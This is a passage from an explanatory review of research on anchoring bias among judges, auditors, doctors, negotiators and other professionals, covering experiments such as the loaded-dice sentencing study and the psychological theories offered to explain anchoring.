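One explanation is that judges in a crowded court have less time to read the file than judges in an experiment, in which case experiments would understate the prosecutor's influence. Another is that the prosecutors had already taken the prior record into account. A court that followed their recommendation would then be using the record indirectly, but a statistical analysis would attribute the record's influence entirely to the recommendation.

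### Damages claimed by a plaintiff

In a civil case, the plaintiff's lawyer has a similar opportunity when asking for damages. The best-known experiment is reported in *The More You Ask for, the More You Get* by Chapman and Bornstein (1996). As Rachlinski and colleagues describe it, participants read about a personal injury case in which the plaintiff's lawyer asked for no specific amount, $20,000, $5 million or $1 billion. The more the lawyer asked for, the more participants awarded, even though the largest request was absurd.

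According to Englich, participants who saw larger requests for money also thought it more likely that the defendant had caused the injuries. A claim for $5 million may suggest that the plaintiff suffered badly, but it is hardly evidence of who caused the injuries.

The participants were ordinary adults, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to American juries but a weak one to trial judges. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a direct comparison of punitive damages, sums meant to punish the defendant, in which juries' awards were more erratic than trial judges' awards. Trial judges might therefore resist a billion-dollar request better than Chapman and Bornstein's participants did. Other research suggests that an excessive request can backfire.

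*Empirical Evidence of Anchoring Effect in Litigations*, by Chang, Chen and Lin, studied Taiwanese lawsuits over trespass on land. Plaintiffs naturally claim more when the land is valuable, so a link between claims and awards need not show anchoring. The Korean data have the same kind of problem. Chang, Chen and Lin partly addressed it by matching the cases with records of land transactions, which gave them an independent measure of the land's value. Both the plaintiff's claim and the defendant's counter-claim significantly influenced less experienced trial judges, but did not significantly influence more experienced ones.

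The contrast between the two groups also suggests that the claims influenced the less experienced trial judges. If claims and awards moved together only because both reflected some feature of the land that the records missed, the awards of experienced trial judges should have followed the claims too, and they did not. This argument assumes that both groups handled similar disputes and that the study included enough experienced trial judges to detect an effect on them.

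### Bias or deference

A prosecutor's demand, like a seller's listing price, carries some information, so a trial judge who moves towards it is not necessarily making a mistake. Kim and Chae criticise earlier researchers for treating the demand as an obstacle to an objective sentence. They think it is more logical to treat it as a professional opinion that the trial judge may consult.

By the formula from the discussion of listing prices, an anchoring index of 0.31 gives the prosecutor's demand the correct weight if its typical error is about one and a half times that of the trial judge's own estimate. The error of a sentence can't be observed directly, but it could be defined as the distance from the average that many trial judges would impose for the same crime. By that standard, the Polish exam suggests that individual trial judges are often far off. The young German trial judges also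 rated their certainty at only 4.5 on a nine-point scale, so they had good reason to listen to others.

Prosecutors usually demand longer sentences than judges impose. Only 131 of the 2,733 Korean sentences were longer than the prosecutor had asked for, and apart from the lightest fifth, sentences were typically between 55 and 67 percent of the demand. But a trial judge who knows this can scale the demand down before using it, and the Korean trial judges apparently do something similar.

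Judges have less reason to defer to the prosecutor's demand than the formula suggests. The prosecutor and the judge have heard the same witnesses and read the same file, so their estimates are no more independent than those of a seller and an agent who have looked at the same neighbouring sales. If prosecutors in other courts resemble those Dhami studied, whose positions had little to do with the characteristics of the case, their demands deserve hardly any weight.

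Trial judges moved about as far when the demand came from a computer science student as when it came from a prosecutor. This is the hardest result to reconcile with deference, because judges who follow prosecutors for their expertise should have moved much less for someone with no legal training. Fear of criticism does not explain it either. Staying close to the demand may protect a trial judge in a real court, but nobody was going to appeal against a sentence in an experiment. Deference and shared responsibility probably do contribute to the agreement between prosecutors and trial judges in real trials, but the student's influence suggests that the number also has an effect of its own, which is a bias.

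Even when judges have good reason to defer to prosecutors, doing so can make sentences less equal. This happens if the prosecutors in a region differ from one another more than its trial judges do, and how long an offender spends in prison then depends partly on which prosecutor happened to get the file. If the prosecutors differ less than the judges, following their demands makes it more likely that people who commit the same crime get the same sentence.

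## Judges and numbers that have no bearing on the case

After the study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack ran more experiments, using numbers that had less and less to do with the law. They published these experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006).

### A journalist's question

In the first experiment, 42 legal professionals worked on the same rape case as in the earlier studies. According to Englich, a journalist asked some of them whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and asked the others the same question about three years. Those asked about three years gave longer sentences. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate an effect size of d = 0.83 for the difference.

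The young trial judges' sentences for this case had standard deviations of about 7 and 9 months. If the spread was similar here, the journalist's question moved the average sentence by between 5 and 8 months.

A court must not base a sentence on what a reporter expects, so a number in a reporter's question is a legally irrelevant anchor. But even a casual question could hint at the usual sentence, because a reporter who has sat through many trials probably has a fair idea of it.

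### A demand declared random

For the next experiment, the researchers recruited 39 practising judges and prosecutors at an educational conference, with an average of 13 years of professional experience. The case concerned a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The participants read the file and the relevant passages of the penal code, and then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The researchers told them in the instructions that the demand had been randomly generated and reflected no legal expertise.

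Participants marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence as if they were the trial judge. Their sentences ranged from acquittal to 12 months on probation and were longer on average after the nine-month demand (d = 0.71).

These participants, like Langeborg and Eriksson's students, had to trust the researchers' statement that the number was random, and nine months is a plausible sentence for a repeat shoplifter.

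### The dice

In the third experiment, the participants generated the number themselves. The 52 junior lawyers received the shoplifting case and a pair of dice, and each wrote the total of their roll into their own questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand in months.

The researchers had loaded the dice so that they always totalled 3 or 9. With fair dice, only about nine of the 52 lawyers would have thrown either total, since on average a 3 turns up twice in 36 throws and a 9 four times. As with Tversky and Kahneman's rigged wheel, the trick does not weaken the result, because the lawyers believed the dice were ordinary.

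They still gave longer sentences after throwing a 9 (d = 0.80). Kahneman later reported in a book that the sentences averaged eight months after a 9 and five months after a 3. That is an anchoring index of 0.5, when it should be 0 because a dice roll has no bearing on the case.

The researchers also asked the lawyers whether the demand had been relevant to their decision, and 79 percent said no. Englich points out that the lawyers answered this question after they had chosen a sentence. Some of the 21 percent who said yes may have noticed that the number had influenced them, without thinking that it should have.

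Unless far more of the yes answers came from one group than from the other, the dice must also have influenced some of the people who called them irrelevant. If the dice had influenced only the 21 percent who answered yes, their average sentence would have had to differ by about 14 months between the two numbers to create an overall difference of three months. But every sentence was between one and 12 months long, so the averages could differ by at most 11 months.

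### What retellings get wrong

The dice experiment is often misdescribed as showing that experienced judges give longer sentences after a high roll. Kahneman writes that German judges with more than 15 years on the bench threw the dice. Rachlinski and colleagues also describe the participants as judges, and they call the crime a robbery when it was shoplifting. The original paper's abstract encourages the mistake about the participants, because it attributes all the results to "experienced legal professionals".

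The people who threw the dice were junior lawyers who had only begun to deal with criminal cases in court. The experienced judges and prosecutors took part in a different experiment, in which they were told that the demand was random. Neither group had both the experience and the proof that the number was random.

Experienced trial judges would probably also have followed the dice, since the two effects were of similar size. But neither experiment tested this, and both were too small to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. Retellings also tend to leave out that the sentences were months on probation. Trial judges might be more careful when setting a prison term.

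### A heckler in the courtroom

Unlike dice throws, shouts from spectators do sometimes occur in real courtrooms. In an experiment Englich published in 2005, a spectator in the rape trial called out either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!". According to her review, the heckler influenced sentences much as the journalist did.

Bystranowski and colleagues list less uniform effect sizes for two comparisons, both with judicial trainees. The effect was large among 90 trainees (d = 0.92), but among another 84 it was only 0.16, which is compatible with no effect. If the true effects were equal, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about three times in a hundred, so something about the second comparison probably made the trainees less responsive to the heckler. The average of the two, about 0.55, is a fairer summary than the larger figure.

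The heckler is also an imperfect test of a number's influence. "Set him free!" implies a sentence of zero but contains no number. It may also suggest that the defendant is innocent or that the public sympathises with him, and either suggestion could sway a trainee without anchoring.

### Numbers that American judges had to ignore

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, who is a federal magistrate judge, have run similar experiments with sitting judges in the United States. They hand out short written cases at judicial conferences and vary one detail. Unlike the German studies, most of their experiments include a control group that sees no anchor.

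In an experiment published in 2001, federal magistrate judges set the damages for a plaintiff who had been badly injured by a delivery truck. The defendant admitted liability. Half of the judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argued that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of lawsuit in federal court. The motion was meritless, and nearly all of them denied it. But the judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 in the control group. The motion had moved the average award 31 percent of the way towards $75,000. The effect size (d) was 0.42, with 116 participants.

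The magistrate judges presumably knew the $75,000 threshold already, so they learned nothing new about the law from it. Rachlinski and colleagues concede, however, that the judges may have taken the motion as a sign that the defendant thought the case was worth very little. A defendant has every reason to pretend this, so it should not have counted for much.

In 2005, the same researchers published an experiment on information that the law forbids trial judges to use. The judges were asked to imagine that they had presided over settlement talks between the parties before the trial, and the materials reminded all of them that such talks are inadmissible at trial. Judges who learned that the plaintiff had been willing to settle for $175,000 gave lower awards than a control group, and those who learned that the plaintiff would accept no less than $10 million gave higher awards than a control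 group. Bystranowski and colleagues give a d of 0.58 for the low demand, with 100 participants, and 0.86 for the high one, with 75.

The low demand is good evidence of what the case was worth, since plaintiffs rarely offer to accept much less than they expect to win. The $10 million demand is much weaker evidence, because plaintiffs often ask for too much as a bargaining tactic, but its effect was at least as large. The judges either failed to discount it or could not put it out of their minds.

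Bankruptcy judges had to set a new interest rate on a trucker's loan and were reminded that the Supreme Court considered the original rate irrelevant. Those who learned that the original rate was 21 percent still set a higher rate than those who did not (d = 0.37, 103 participants).

### An award on a television show

In 2009, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich published an experiment on whether judges' damage awards were affected by a number that should have had almost no weight. Administrative law judges read about a woman whose supervisor had insulted her with racial epithets and fired her when she complained. In her testimony she mentioned a "court TV show" in which a similar plaintiff had received damages. Half of the judges learned the amount, $415,300. The median award was $50,000 among judges who learned the amount and $6,250 among those who did not.

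Awards rose eightfold, but the anchoring index is only about 0.11 because the anchor was so high. The ratio between the awards is more informative when amounts of money can differ by a factor of a hundred.

Rachlinski and colleagues repeated the experiment for their 2015 paper with a different injury and 242 judges in Ohio, of whom 226 gave an award. The plaintiff, a schoolteacher, had lost his right arm. He mentioned a television case in which "a victim like me" had won either $150,000, $10 million or an unspecified amount, and the materials told the judges that they had sustained an objection to the remark as irrelevant. The researchers also tested a remedy. Half of the judges read about a newspaper article that listed awards in three real cases: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1,050,000 for an amputated leg and crippling back pain, and $11 million for a young man left quadriplegic and brain-damaged.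 These were the median awards:

| Award on the television show | Without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| No amount | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Without the article, the medians moved $250,000 in each direction, but only the effect of the low anchor held up in every analysis. The $10 million anchor had no reliable effect in tests that used all the awards and not just the median. This result is much weaker than the one from 2009. One explanation is that trial judges have a better sense of what an arm is worth than of what an insult is worth, and another is that they dismissed $10 million as absurd.

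The low anchor still influenced judges who read the article. The article also raised awards in general, perhaps because the $11 million it mentioned was another anchor. It seemed to remove the high anchor's influence on the median award, although it is unclear whether the high anchor had much influence to begin with.

### Damage caps

Another of the 2015 experiments used a number that trial judges know from the law, Canada's cap on damages for pain and suffering. The Supreme Court set the cap in 1978, and it rises with inflation. The researchers expected their case, which involved lasting neck pain, headaches and numbness, to be worth between $30,000 and $50,000. They gave it to 115 Canadian trial judges and reminded half of them of the exact cap, which was between $332,236 and $367,160 depending on the year. The median award was $85,000 with the reminder and $57,500 without it.

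The effect was stronger among 65 newly elected trial judges in New York, who had no judicial experience. Those who read that a $750,000 cap applied to the case gave a median award of $250,000, compared with $100,000 in the control group. Nobody in either group wanted to award more than $750,000, so the cap should not have affected their awards.

A cap has some bearing on a case, because a trial judge can infer from it roughly what the worst injuries are worth, and therefore where a sore neck belongs on the scale. That could excuse the beginners in New York for being influenced by it, but it is a weaker excuse for the Canadians, who already knew about the cap and had at least a rough idea of its size.

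The Canadian results also depended on who mentioned the cap. The median award rose from $45,000 to $100,000 when the defendant mentioned it, from $87,500 to $97,500 when the plaintiff did, and from $55,000 to $60,000 when the mention wasn't attributed to anyone. If only the number had mattered, the speaker should have made no difference. Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that a defendant who brings up the cap seems afraid of a very large award, which would make the mention a hint about the case rather than an anchor.

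The pattern could also be noise. The researchers tested the three versions in different years. The control groups read what appears to be the same text, yet their medians ranged from $45,000 to $87,500, because each group had fewer than 20 judges. Groups that small cannot reliably show that one version worked better than another.

### Months or years

Rachlinski and colleagues also tested whether judges give different sentences in months than in years. They asked 135 American judges, most of them from state courts, to sentence a man who had stabbed another customer in a bar and pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. The 71 who answered in years gave 9.7 years on average. The 60 who answered in months gave 66.4 months on average, or about 5.5 years.

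This is not strictly anchoring, because nobody saw a number before deciding. The researchers doubt that participants took the unit as a clue to how serious the crime was, although some states do use months for minor crimes and years for serious ones. They argue that the difference was too large to come from the few participants who worked under such a system, and that no experienced judge would mistake manslaughter for a minor crime.

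They think a figure like 108 months looks too long even to people who consider nine years about right. This fits their view that trial judges have no stable way of turning what an offender deserves into a length of time.

### The previous defendant

A trial judge often sentences several people in one morning, and the number that precedes one defendant's sentence is then the sentence of another. Rachlinski and colleagues gave newly appointed military judges, judges in Arizona and Dutch judges two unrelated cases, a manslaughter and a much less serious assault or threat. Half of each group sentenced the manslaughter first. These were the average sentences in years:

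| Group | Lesser crime, sentenced first | Lesser crime, after the manslaughter | Manslaughter, sentenced first | Manslaughter, after the lesser crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 military judges | 1.15 | 1.61 | 8.52 | 6.65 |
| 39 Arizona judges | 0.56 | 0.82 | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| 62 Dutch judges | 0.14 | 0.76 | 6.46 | 5.79 |

(The Dutch figures include suspended sentences, and four of the military judges sentenced only the manslaughter.)

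All three groups gave the lesser crime, a threat, a significantly longer sentence when they sentenced the manslaughter first. The Dutch average for the threat was then about nine months instead of less than two. The manslaughter sentence differed significantly only among the military judges, who gave almost two years less when they sentenced the threat first.

The researchers looked for but found no sign of the opposite, a contrast effect in which a threat with an unloaded pistol would look trivial next to a killing and get a shorter sentence.

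The case order experiment comes closer to a meaningless anchor than the settlement demands or the damage caps do, because one defendant's punishment has no bearing on what another deserves. But the participants read about a killing as well as writing down a number, and the killing may have put them in a harsher mood. That would not explain why the military judges gave shorter sentences for manslaughter after considering a minor threat, so the number probably played a part.

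### After a murder sentence in Chicago

Something similar happens in real courts. Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, examined 117,915 felony sentences by 56 trial judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, from 2011 to 2022. First-degree murder carries at least 20 years there. In the ten days after sentencing a murderer, judges sentenced other defendants to 97 more days on average, an increase of 13 percent.

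To separate this from general trends, Srinivasan compared each of these judges with others in the same courthouse who had not sentenced a murderer around that time. He controlled for the class of felony and for the defendant's race, sex and age. Before the murder sentence, the two groups' sentences differed in length by less than five days on average. Afterwards they diverged sharply and then slowly converged again. Srinivasan estimates that about 6 percent of defendants come before a trial judge who has sentenced a murderer in the previous ten days.

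Srinivasan calls the effect "anchoring-like" because he can't show that the length of the murder sentence caused it. A trial judge who sentences a murderer has also heard about the crime and may have seen the victim's family. This could leave the judge angry, frightened or convinced that violent crime is more common than it is. Srinivasan thinks emotion is an unlikely explanation, because the effect took about 40 days to fade and these judges deal with violent crime all the time, but he does not rule it out.

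The effect was also 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer. If only the number mattered, it should affect the next sentence equally, whoever the defendant was. The murderer's sentence may still be an anchor that comes to mind more easily when the next defendant resembles the murderer, but then the trial judge must be remembering the person as well as the number.

Another possible explanation is that trial judges who expect a demanding murder hearing postpone other difficult cases until it is over, so the sentences that follow are longer because the crimes were worse. Srinivasan found that the share of serious felonies was about two percentage points higher in the ten days after a murder sentence. He controlled for the class of felony, so this shift cannot explain the result, but crimes may also have been worse within each class. However, lawyers and the court usually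 agree on hearing dates weeks or months in advance, which makes such postponements less likely.

Clerical errors may provide a cleaner test, because a mistake on a form has nothing to do with how serious the crime was. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of Maryland sentencing forms that officials had filled in incorrectly. The incorrect recommendations influenced the sentences, but the trial judges presumably thought they were correct, so they were deferring to a wrong number rather than one they knew to be meaningless.

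### How strong the evidence is

The German experiments have the most clearly irrelevant numbers but the smallest samples. The experiments with the journalist, the random demand and the dice had 133 participants in total, and each result alone is compatible with a true effect size (d) from just above zero to about 1.4 or 1.5. Together, they narrow the range to roughly 0.4 to 1.1. An effect of zero is therefore unlikely, provided the researchers did not leave similar experiments unpublished.

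Small studies also tend to overstate effects. With about 20 people per group, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so smaller effects usually go unreported. In legal studies, the average effect of high against low anchors is 0.62 after correction for publication bias. If that were the true effect here, each of the three experiments would have had about an even chance of a significant result, and the chance that all three succeeded would have been about one in seven. These odds are a reason to expect that the true effect of the dice is somewhat smaller than 0.80, though they are not suspicious in themselves.

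None of the three included a group without an anchor. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack defended this choice, saying that people who see no number may make one up, and that they wanted to know whether anchors matter, not which anchor matters more. Without such a group, the results don't show whether the 3 shortened sentences, the 9 lengthened them, or both. They also don't show what sentence these lawyers would normally have given the shoplifter, or how far either number moved them from it.

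The American experiments have control groups and mostly larger samples, but the numbers they use usually carry some meaning. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge this about their earlier work and point out that only the dice were obviously irrelevant. They also worry that the dice were so strange that participants may not have taken the task seriously. Someone who finds the experiment silly may write down the first number that comes to mind, which would make anchoring look stronger than it is in court, or may deliberately ignore the dice, which would make it look weaker.

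All of these experiments used hypothetical cases, which participants may not take as seriously as real ones. Srinivasan's data suggest that irrelevant events also influence sentences in real cases, although the effect he found is a modest 13 percent and a number may not have caused it.

The famous dice experiment has no direct replication among the 29 studies that Bystranowski and colleagues collected. Their search ended in 2019 and included unpublished work, for which they wrote to more than 30 researchers and received 28 replies. The closest to a replication is a fourth experiment in the original paper, in which the same team used the dice again to study how the effect arises. Glöckner and Englich's later experiments also suggest that irrelevant anchors have an effect, but their numbers came from unrelated cases and one of the original researchers was involved.

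A proper replication would not be expensive. Researchers would need about 55 people for each of the two numbers, plus a control group that throws no dice, to have a nine in ten chance of detecting an effect of 0.62. If the participants were experienced trial judges, it would also be the first test of what most people believe the original experiment showed.

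## Auditors, doctors, negotiators and other professionals

Unlike judges setting a sentence, many professionals estimate quantities that have a true value, such as a company's earnings next year or the chance that a patient has a blood clot. Researchers have found anchoring effects in most of the occupations they have tested, but the effects vary widely in size.

### Auditors and their clients' figures

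*Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing* (Joyce and Biddle, 1981) tested whether auditors follow statistical theory when they handle uncertain evidence. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Orr and Guthrie, 2006) describes one of the experiments, in which auditors estimated how many in every 1,000 audited companies had a case of management fraud. One group first said whether the number was above 10 and estimated 16.5, while the other first said whether it was above 200 and estimated 43.1.

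The anchoring index is only 0.14 because the high anchor was so extreme, but the second estimate was 2.6 times the first. Auditors have no reliable figure to use here because undiscovered fraud never enters the statistics.

In an ordinary audit, the anchor is more likely to be the client's own figure. Kinney and Uecker (1982) found signs of anchoring in two routine tasks: judging whether a client's recorded amounts looked plausible, and judging from a sample of records how well a company's internal controls worked. The results on the first task suggest that auditors should work out what amount to expect before they look at the recorded one, which comes from an interested party and is what they are supposed to test. For the second task, Kinney and Uecker described a procedure that limits anchoring, and the American accountants' institute used the results in its auditing standard on sampling.

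*Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, an experiment with 85 auditors in Switzerland, also found anchoring, but its tasks were much simpler than a real audit. There is also some evidence from real audits. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk* found that auditors acted more cautiously with clients who looked relatively risky, even after accounting for the clients' actual risk.

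### Doctors who changed their estimates but not their treatment

Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, mailed a fictitious case to family doctors in Iowa, and 191 replied. A 32-year-old woman had a cough, chest pain and a slight fever. Some of her test results suggested a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung, and others suggested she didn't have one. Each doctor said whether the chance of an embolism was more or less than a given number, either 1 percent or 90 percent, and then gave their own estimate. The estimates averaged 23 percent after the low anchor and 53 percent after the high one, an anchoring index of 0.34.

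Some of the doctors had read that a patient advocacy group would review their answers, and had to justify them in writing. Their averages were 21 and 54 percent, compared with 24 and 53 percent for the others, so making them accountable did not reduce the effect.

The doctors also chose what to do next, and the anchors had no detectable effect on that choice. Most decided to order tests, whichever anchor they had seen. This makes sense, because a doctor who thinks there is a 23 percent chance of a potentially fatal clot has about as much reason to order a scan as one who thinks the chance is 53 percent.

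Brewer and colleagues prefer a different explanation. They suggest that a high anchor raises the estimate but also makes any given estimate feel lower. To a doctor who has just considered 90 percent, 50 percent may not seem like much, so the two effects could cancel out. Under either explanation, the anchor could still do harm if the doctor gave the estimate to a patient who had to decide what to do.

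Brewer and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with HIV-positive patients, who estimated the chance of infecting a partner after a condom broke. With the same two anchors, the 81 patients in the analysis gave averages of 43 and 64 percent, an anchoring index of 0.24. The anchors moved doctors' estimates further than patients'. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the patients' answers contained more random error. That could explain a smaller effect size, but it explains a smaller index poorly, because random error widens the spread of answers without narrowing the gap between the averages. The difference between the two scenarios is a more likely cause.

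In medicine, "anchoring" more often means settling too early on one diagnosis. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports on a study of 108,019 heart failure patients who arrived at emergency rooms short of breath. Doctors were less likely to check for an embolism when the patients had mentioned their heart failure on arrival. But the study didn't test the effect of a number, and patients who mention heart failure may have good reason to think it is the cause.

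### Forecasts of returns and earnings

Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen (2008), in *How Much Does Expertise Reduce Behavioral Biases?*, compared 300 Scandinavian financial professionals with 213 university students. In three experiments, they varied the background information that people saw before estimating future stock returns. The students' long-term estimates showed a very large anchoring effect. The effect was much smaller among the professionals but still significant, even for the more experienced ones. Like the estate agents in Tucson, the professionals did not realise that the figures for past returns had influenced them.

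Past returns are reasonable evidence about future ones. Under the weighting formula for listing prices, people should rely more on such evidence when their own estimates are poor, so the students had better reason than the professionals to shift their estimates a lot. The professionals' smaller shift is what better knowledge would produce, so it does not show that they were less biased.

Analysts' earnings forecasts are better evidence of a mistake, because companies later publish the true figure. Cen, Hilary and Wei (2012) found that analysts were too optimistic about firms whose forecast earnings per share were below the industry median and too pessimistic about firms above it. Both errors put the forecast too close to the median. If analysts gave the median its proper weight, their errors would not be predictable in this way.

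The median also deserves little weight, because earnings per share depend on how many shares a company has issued. If a company splits each share in two, its earnings per share fall by half even though it earns just as much. Analysts may flatter weak firms for other reasons, but that would not explain their pessimism about strong ones.

### Opening offers

In a negotiation, the anchor is often one side's opening offer. Orr and Guthrie pooled 19 results from 16 articles on simulated negotiations. The average correlation between the anchor and the outcome was 0.497, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive relationship.

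Orr and Guthrie take this to mean that each extra dollar in the opening offer adds about 50 cents to the final price, but a correlation does not measure that. In one study they include, by Bottom and Paese, buyers of a used truck received a tip that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 from someone else. The average price rose from $18,110 with the lowest tip to $19,733 with the highest, or 32 cents per dollar, although the correlation listed for the study is 0.78. The tip was also useful information, because a buyer who believes the seller can get $20,000 elsewhere has to offer about that much, even if unbiased.

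Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, criticise Orr and Guthrie for including anchors that were not first offers. Their own meta-analysis, which covers 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants, found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value of the agreement. On a scale almost identical to d, negotiators who made the first offer did better than those who waited by 0.42, and ambitious first offers did better than moderate ones by 1.14.

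Negotiators who made ambitious first offers also reached fewer deals (an effect of −0.42), and the people who received those offers were less satisfied with the negotiation (−0.40). In two further experiments with 2,121 participants, Petrowsky and colleagues traced the failed negotiations to anger at the offer. Studies that look only at the final price omit these failures, much as data on home sales omit overpriced houses that never sold. First offers had less effect when the two sides had to settle several issues, not just a price.

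### Whether experienced negotiators resist

Orr and Guthrie report a correlation of 0.37 for experienced negotiators and 0.51 for novices. They are cautious about the difference because there were few experienced negotiators and the margins of error overlap.

Experts and novices may not differ at all. Orr and Guthrie's table classes only two groups as experts: 29 managers, with a correlation of 0.78, and 60 car mechanics and dealers, with 0.39. The average weighted by group size is about 0.52, practically the same as for novices. The lower figure for experts may come from a mix-up between studies. When Orr and Guthrie give mid-level managers as an example of experts, they cite a study by Brodt, but their table counts Brodt's participants as novices. The correlation in Brodt's study was 0.30, and averaging it with the result for car mechanics and dealers gives about 0.37.

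Negotiators' knowledge of the deal seems to have mattered more. The correlation was 0.38 when those who received the anchor also knew something about the other side's position, such as its costs or the worst price it would accept, and 0.54 when the anchor was the only prominent price. If the studies were otherwise comparable, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time.

### Offers that are too precise

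A seller who asks for $9,873 instead of $10,000 usually sets a stronger anchor, perhaps because the buyer assumes someone has worked the price out carefully. In a 2016 study by Loschelder, Friese, Schaerer and Galinsky, who all later worked on the newer meta-analysis, amateurs moved further towards an opening offer the more precise it was. Experts also responded to some precision, but very precise offers had less effect on them because they took the excessive detail as a sign of incompetence. This did not happen when the seller gave a convincing reason for the figure.

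The experts in these experiments still generally followed anchors, but they could resist one way of presenting a number because they knew how people in their trade arrive at a price. A jeweller, for example, knows that nobody can value a second-hand ring to the nearest dollar.

### Insurers and arbitrators

Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment in which insurance professionals advised on a claim by a student who had broken three ribs and an arm in a car accident. The policy limit was either $150,000 or $500,000. Nobody recommended paying the full limit, but the most they would pay averaged $51,111 with the lower limit and $79,352 with the higher one. The medians were only $10,000 apart, so a few high answers probably account for much of the difference. A second anchoring experiment with insurers found no significant effect.

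Guthrie and Rachlinski (2006) conclude in *Insurers, Illusions of Judgment & Litigation* that insurers have cognitive biases but decide more rationally than other people involved in lawsuits. This may be because insurers see many similar cases and find out how they end. But Guthrie and Rachlinski point out that this feedback may be poor, because an insurer who settles a case seldom learns what it was worth.

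International arbitrators decide disputes between companies, or between foreign investors and governments, in place of national courts. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* (Franck, van Aaken and colleagues, 2018) reports the first experiments on how arbitrators make decisions. One hypothesis was that both relevant and irrelevant numbers influence arbitrators when they award damages.

Franck and colleagues had expected national judges to do better than arbitrators, but the arbitrators did at least as well as the judges in earlier research. The comparison is rough, because the two groups worked on different problems at different times. It also covers all the experiments, including tests of other biases such as overrating one's own abilities, so it doesn't measure how strongly anchors influenced the arbitrators.

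### What the professionals who resisted knew

Experience alone does not distinguish the professionals who resisted anchors from those who did not. The more experienced financial professionals showed a significant anchoring effect, and the Iowa doctors' answers shifted by 30 percentage points on a question from their own field.

The groups that resisted the anchor better seem to have had another figure to compare it with. Financial professionals probably knew roughly what stocks had returned over the long run, and many students did not. An insurer who has settled dozens of claims for broken arms has a price in mind before reading the policy limit. *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement* found a similar benefit among auditors who estimated an error rate from a sample. Those who also had the previous year's results appeared to anchor less on this year's sample, because they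 were less confident that it was representative.

The negotiation studies suggest that this knowledge can help even without experience. Most of the negotiators who knew the other side's position were students or other novices, and they knew it only because the researchers had told them. But this is a comparison between different studies, none of which measured how much the insurers or the financial professionals already knew.

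Having one's own figure or expectation does not guarantee a better answer. Morris (1993), in *Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions and Over-reliance on Negative Information*, found that auditors started from a negative expectation, which acted as an internal anchor, and relied too heavily on negative information. Students did not have this anchor. Suspicion may help auditors resist a client's flattering figures, but it can also pull their estimates too far the other way.

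## Why an expert might be moved by a number known to be meaningless

Most of the junior lawyers who threw dice said the total was irrelevant to the shoplifter's sentence, yet it influenced them. Psychologists explain this in several ways, which lead to different predictions about experts.

Suppose a trial judge has to sentence the same shoplifter. Left to herself, she would choose six months on probation and consider anything from four to eight months defensible. She throws the dice and gets a 9. She can't take this as a hint, because she threw the dice herself, so something else must explain why her sentence goes up.

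### Adjustment that stops too early

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and move away from it, but not far enough. Epley and Gilovich later developed this idea into a loop, which Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) set out step by step in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. A person checks whether a number is plausible, changes it if it isn't, and repeats this until a number passes. On this account, a trial judge who throws a 9 rejects nine months as too harsh, tries eight, finds it defensible and stops. If she had thrown a 3, she would have worked upwards and stopped at four.

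Knowing that the dice are meaningless doesn't protect the judge, because the nine can influence her even though she rejects it. She may well think she has corrected for it.

If both anchors lie outside the plausible range, the gap between the two sentences equals the width of that range. The gap is four months for this trial judge and two for a colleague who considers only five to seven months defensible. Expertise, including years on the bench, should therefore reduce anchoring only if it narrows the range. The lawyers who rolled dice gave average sentences of five and eight months, as one would expect if their typical range ran from five to eight.

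Mussweiler and colleagues object that plausible anchors also influence judgment. If the trial judge thinks nine months is acceptable, she has no reason to adjust and should impose exactly nine. The adjustment account cannot explain why someone who finds nine acceptable would answer seven.

### Facts that fit the number

Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. The trial judge first considers whether nine months could be right by looking for facts that would justify it. For example, this is the woman's twelfth theft, and earlier punishments evidently did not stop her. When the judge then chooses a sentence, these facts are still fresh in her mind and count for more than the ones she did not look for, such as the small value of the goods.

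This would explain why discounting the meaningless number from the dice is not enough. The facts are true and relevant, so she has no reason to discount them.

It is less clear what selective accessibility predicts for experts, as a simple model shows. Suppose a sentence is 12 months multiplied by the incriminating share of the arguments that come to mind. A novice thinks of two arguments on each side and arrives at six months. Considering whether nine months is right brings two more incriminating arguments to mind, so the novice now has four out of six and arrives at eight months. An experienced trial judge starts with six on each side. If considering nine months also brings two more incriminating arguments to her mind, she has eight out of 14 and arrives at just under seven months. But if her greater experience supplies six more instead of two, she has 12 out of 18 and arrives at eight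 months, like the novice.

Expertise therefore helps only if the number of facts an expert knows that fit the anchor grows more slowly than her knowledge in general. Englich doubts that it does, and suggests that experts may find more such facts than novices, or at least no fewer, because they remember similar cases. Mussweiler and colleagues cite a finding by Chapman and Johnson that people with more information about the quantity were more anchored. But an expert who remembers the usual sentence for a twelfth theft can answer without weighing the facts again.

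### A distorted scale

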